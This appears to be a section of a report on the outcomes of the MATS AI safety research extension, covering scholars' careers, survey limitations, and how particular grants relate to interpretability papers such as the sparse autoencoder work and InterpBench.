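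Both readings leave some doubt about how demanding the reviewers were. Besides NeurIPS, some of the 5.1 scholars had in mind an interpretability workshop at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept shorter and less finished papers, and MATS doesn't say whether it counted workshop papers.

No scholar dropped out, and all of them worked full time. Equal numbers said their output fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

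### Where they went next

By early December 2024, 61% of the 18 respondents were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. MATS also broke the group down by type of work:

| Situation | Share | People (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Technical AI safety organisation | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
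| No job or funding | 17% | 3 |

These categories cover 15 people. One of the others co-founded Decode Research, a new organisation focused on safety. MATS also says that about 17% found work at established organisations. That is two more people than the table shows at safety organisations, and those two would account for the rest.

For the largest group, the extension had led to more independent research but not yet to a stable job, so many of the people counted as working on AI safety probably still depended on grants. In the survey near the end of the extension, 30% to 50% of respondents raised worries about money, including computing costs and reliance on grants.

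Results were worst for scholars who wanted to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI models. Several had tried, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One respondent joined a frontier lab in a technical role unrelated to safety. At least one person who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. Other plans succeeded more often. Two scholars started or continued a PhD that had been their first choice, and one who was hired by a safety organisation said they probably wouldn't have been hired without MATS.

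These comparisons between plans and outcomes rest on very few people, because MATS needed to know both for the same scholar. Five months is also a short time to find a research job. But MATS was worried about the three unemployed respondents and attributed such cases partly to its own failure to prepare scholars for life after the program. It thought some scholars had no backup plan, while others lacked the skills or experience employers wanted or struggled to move from a supervised program into industry.

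### What the extra months gave them

Scholars mostly valued the time to finish experiments and write papers. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more room to explore and to work with people supervised by other mentors. Some scholars found the same freedom isolating.

Research managers helped scholars with planning, accountability, morale and getting more out of their mentors. Scholars found them more useful in the extension than in the main program. Junior scholars who had never had a manager were sometimes unsure what to ask for. In one case MATS described, new scholars were extending the research of an earlier scholar they didn't know. An introduction at the start could have saved them several weeks.

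MATS mainly proposed changes to career support. In the 5.1 extension, research managers had encouraged career planning without a set process. MATS wanted regular career coaching during the extension, realistic backup plans, help with job applications, and a way to identify early which scholars might struggle, for example because of visas or skill gaps. It also considered adding research managers, milestones tied to conference deadlines, and more contact between remote scholars and the rest of the cohort.

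### From grants to papers

Individual grants give a more concrete picture, but it is easy to credit the extension with research that scholars had already done. This could happen with Hoagy Cunningham's LTFF grant for work on sparse coding, because there is a well-known paper on that subject.

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes AI models hard to understand. To address this, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a list of learned features. A penalty pushed it to use only a few features at a time. Many of the features had a recognisable meaning, such as one that responded to apostrophes.

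To test this at scale, the team had one AI model write a description of each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. The new features scored better than individual neurons and several standard alternatives, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The autoencoder's reconstructions also lost information. When the researchers substituted them for the activity in one layer of a small model, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

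The paper came out in September 2023. The 4.1 extension began on 18 September, so at most the last two weeks of the work could have fallen within it. Zhang and colleagues date Cunningham's grant to October. The project had begun before the main program. An early blog post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, describes reproducing a result by former Conjecture researchers on simulated data and gives a plan to continue "in the lead-up to SERI MATS".

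A list of extension grants would miss most of the support behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. In their acknowledgements, they credit MATS, funded by AI Safety Support, with helping Cunningham. They mention LTFF only as a supporter of another author, Logan Riggs, and Open Philanthropy as a supporter of a third, Robert Huben. CoreWeave provided computing, and OpenAI gave credits for using its models.

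The extension may deserve credit for what followed. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the reference list of *SplInterp* (2025), a later paper on the same method. Some of the revisions could have been made during the extension. Cunningham also co-authored Anthropic's 2024 paper applying sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. That looks like a good career outcome, but the September paper may have mattered more to it than the months that followed.

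Researchers and grantmakers also disagreed about how valuable the research was. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of LTFF's payout report, thought that work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic was among 2023's most meaningful advances in AI safety. Zhang and colleagues report that a senior researcher who saw a draft objected strongly. This researcher thought Anthropic's work was far more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on, whereas the independent work had not settled the question. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

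Iván Arcuschin's grant has a clearer connection to the extension. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of small AI models for testing interpretability methods. Researchers often claim to have found the circuit, or set of internal parts, that a model uses for a task, but they rarely know the true circuit and so can't check. The team therefore trained models to use circuits chosen in advance. During training, they swapped internal activity between inputs and penalised a model if parts outside the chosen circuit affected its answer.

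They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. One of them, ACDC, clearly beat a method that had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison, and roughly matched another. The models are tiny and each performs a single task, so the ranking may not hold for large language models. The team has since expanded the collection to 86 models.

This paper came out in July 2024, the last month of 5.1. Gupta and colleagues describe it as a product of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort and say that AI Safety Support and LTFF funded three of its four authors. They also thank Matt Wearden, a MATS staff member, for feedback on the manuscript. The date, funders and feedback all fit the extension well, but the acknowledgements don't distinguish the extension from the main program, where the project may have begun.

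Arcuschin's grant also covered only part of the paper's cost. Rohan Gupta ran the experiments and Thomas Kwa supplied early code, both with their own funding, while FAR.AI paid for the computing. Kwa had an LTFF grant from December 2023 for several other interpretability projects, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe it as an extension grant.

Arjun Panickssery's extension grant dates from March 2024. His paper on the same subject, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, came out that April, the month the extension began. Most of the research must have come before the extension, though the grant could have paid for revisions and follow-up experiments.

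The other case is a project on bilinear layers, a simplified building block that makes a model's workings easier to read from its weights. The first paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (June 2024), acknowledges AI Safety Camp, a separate program where the work began. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (October 2024) also acknowledges MATS for supporting two members of the team. October fell within 6.1, but the acknowledgement could equally refer to that summer's main program.

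In its funding proposal, LISA named five recent papers with authors who worked mainly from its office: the sparse autoencoder paper, *Copy Suppression*, *How to Catch an AI Liar*, *The Reversal Curse* and *Taken out of context*. Authors who worked at LISA were not necessarily extension scholars. LISA also opened in the month the sparse autoencoder paper came out, so the office can have contributed very little to that paper.

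LISA also claimed more broadly that its residents had helped develop new research agendas through the MATS extension. Its examples included sparse autoencoders and developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's abilities form during training. It's fair to say that Cunningham helped develop sparse autoencoders, but the idea didn't start in the extension.

### What happened to earlier alumni

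Surveys of all MATS alumni cover more people and a longer period. In early to mid 2024, 72 former scholars responded to a MATS survey, or 46% of those in its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. The published results do not separate respondents who had done an extension from those who had not, and the survey did not include anyone from 5.1.

Of these alumni, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. In the 5.1 study, independent researchers outnumbered those at established organisations by about two to one. The earlier alumni had had longer to look for jobs, which may explain much of the difference. One of these earlier alumni was about to join a safety team at Anthropic, so MATS scholars could get such jobs, although there were no similar successes in 5.1.

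About 68% of the earlier alumni had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Comparing this with the 75% in 5.1 is almost no help in judging the extension, because MATS counted codebases in the 5.1 figure and many of the earlier alumni may have done an extension themselves.

Several alumni had started organisations, including Cadenza Labs, PRISM Eval and Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. These may be among MATS's most important results, but the respondents credited MATS as a whole rather than the extension specifically. Only one respondent mentioned the extension by name, a PhD student who was developing an idea from 3.1 into a research project. Another had joined LISA through MATS and made many useful contacts there. A third had found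 short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

### Why the extension's own effect is unknown

Half of the 36 scholars responded to the 5.1 follow-up, and 11 of those 18 (61%) worked full time on AI safety. The true share for the cohort was between 31%, if none of the other 18 scholars did, and 81%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but scholars whose careers were going well may have been more willing to talk to MATS, in which case 61% is too high.

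Even a complete survey would not by itself show how much difference the extension made, because the scholars were selected for it. People with a mentor's backing and usually a grant would often have published and found safety work anyway, some perhaps through a PhD or a job they turned down to stay in MATS.

Asking scholars what would have happened otherwise only partly solves this. In the alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" can mean considerable doubt. Only 10% told MATS that the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 8% that it had made the work much better. A few thought they might have become better engineers by staying in their jobs or spending more time coding. The questions were about the whole program, so the answers don't measure the effect of an extra four months.

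The fourteen people who applied for 5.1 and did not take part are a useful comparison group, but MATS does not appear to have published results for them. Following both scholars who narrowly missed a grant and those who narrowly won one would give a better idea of what the money achieved, although the numbers would be small and some unsuccessful applicants would have found other support.

MATS also does not appear to have published a follow-up like the 5.1 study for the 2025 extensions. The 5.1 results are a poor substitute for data on those extensions, especially 8.1, which was longer and centrally funded.
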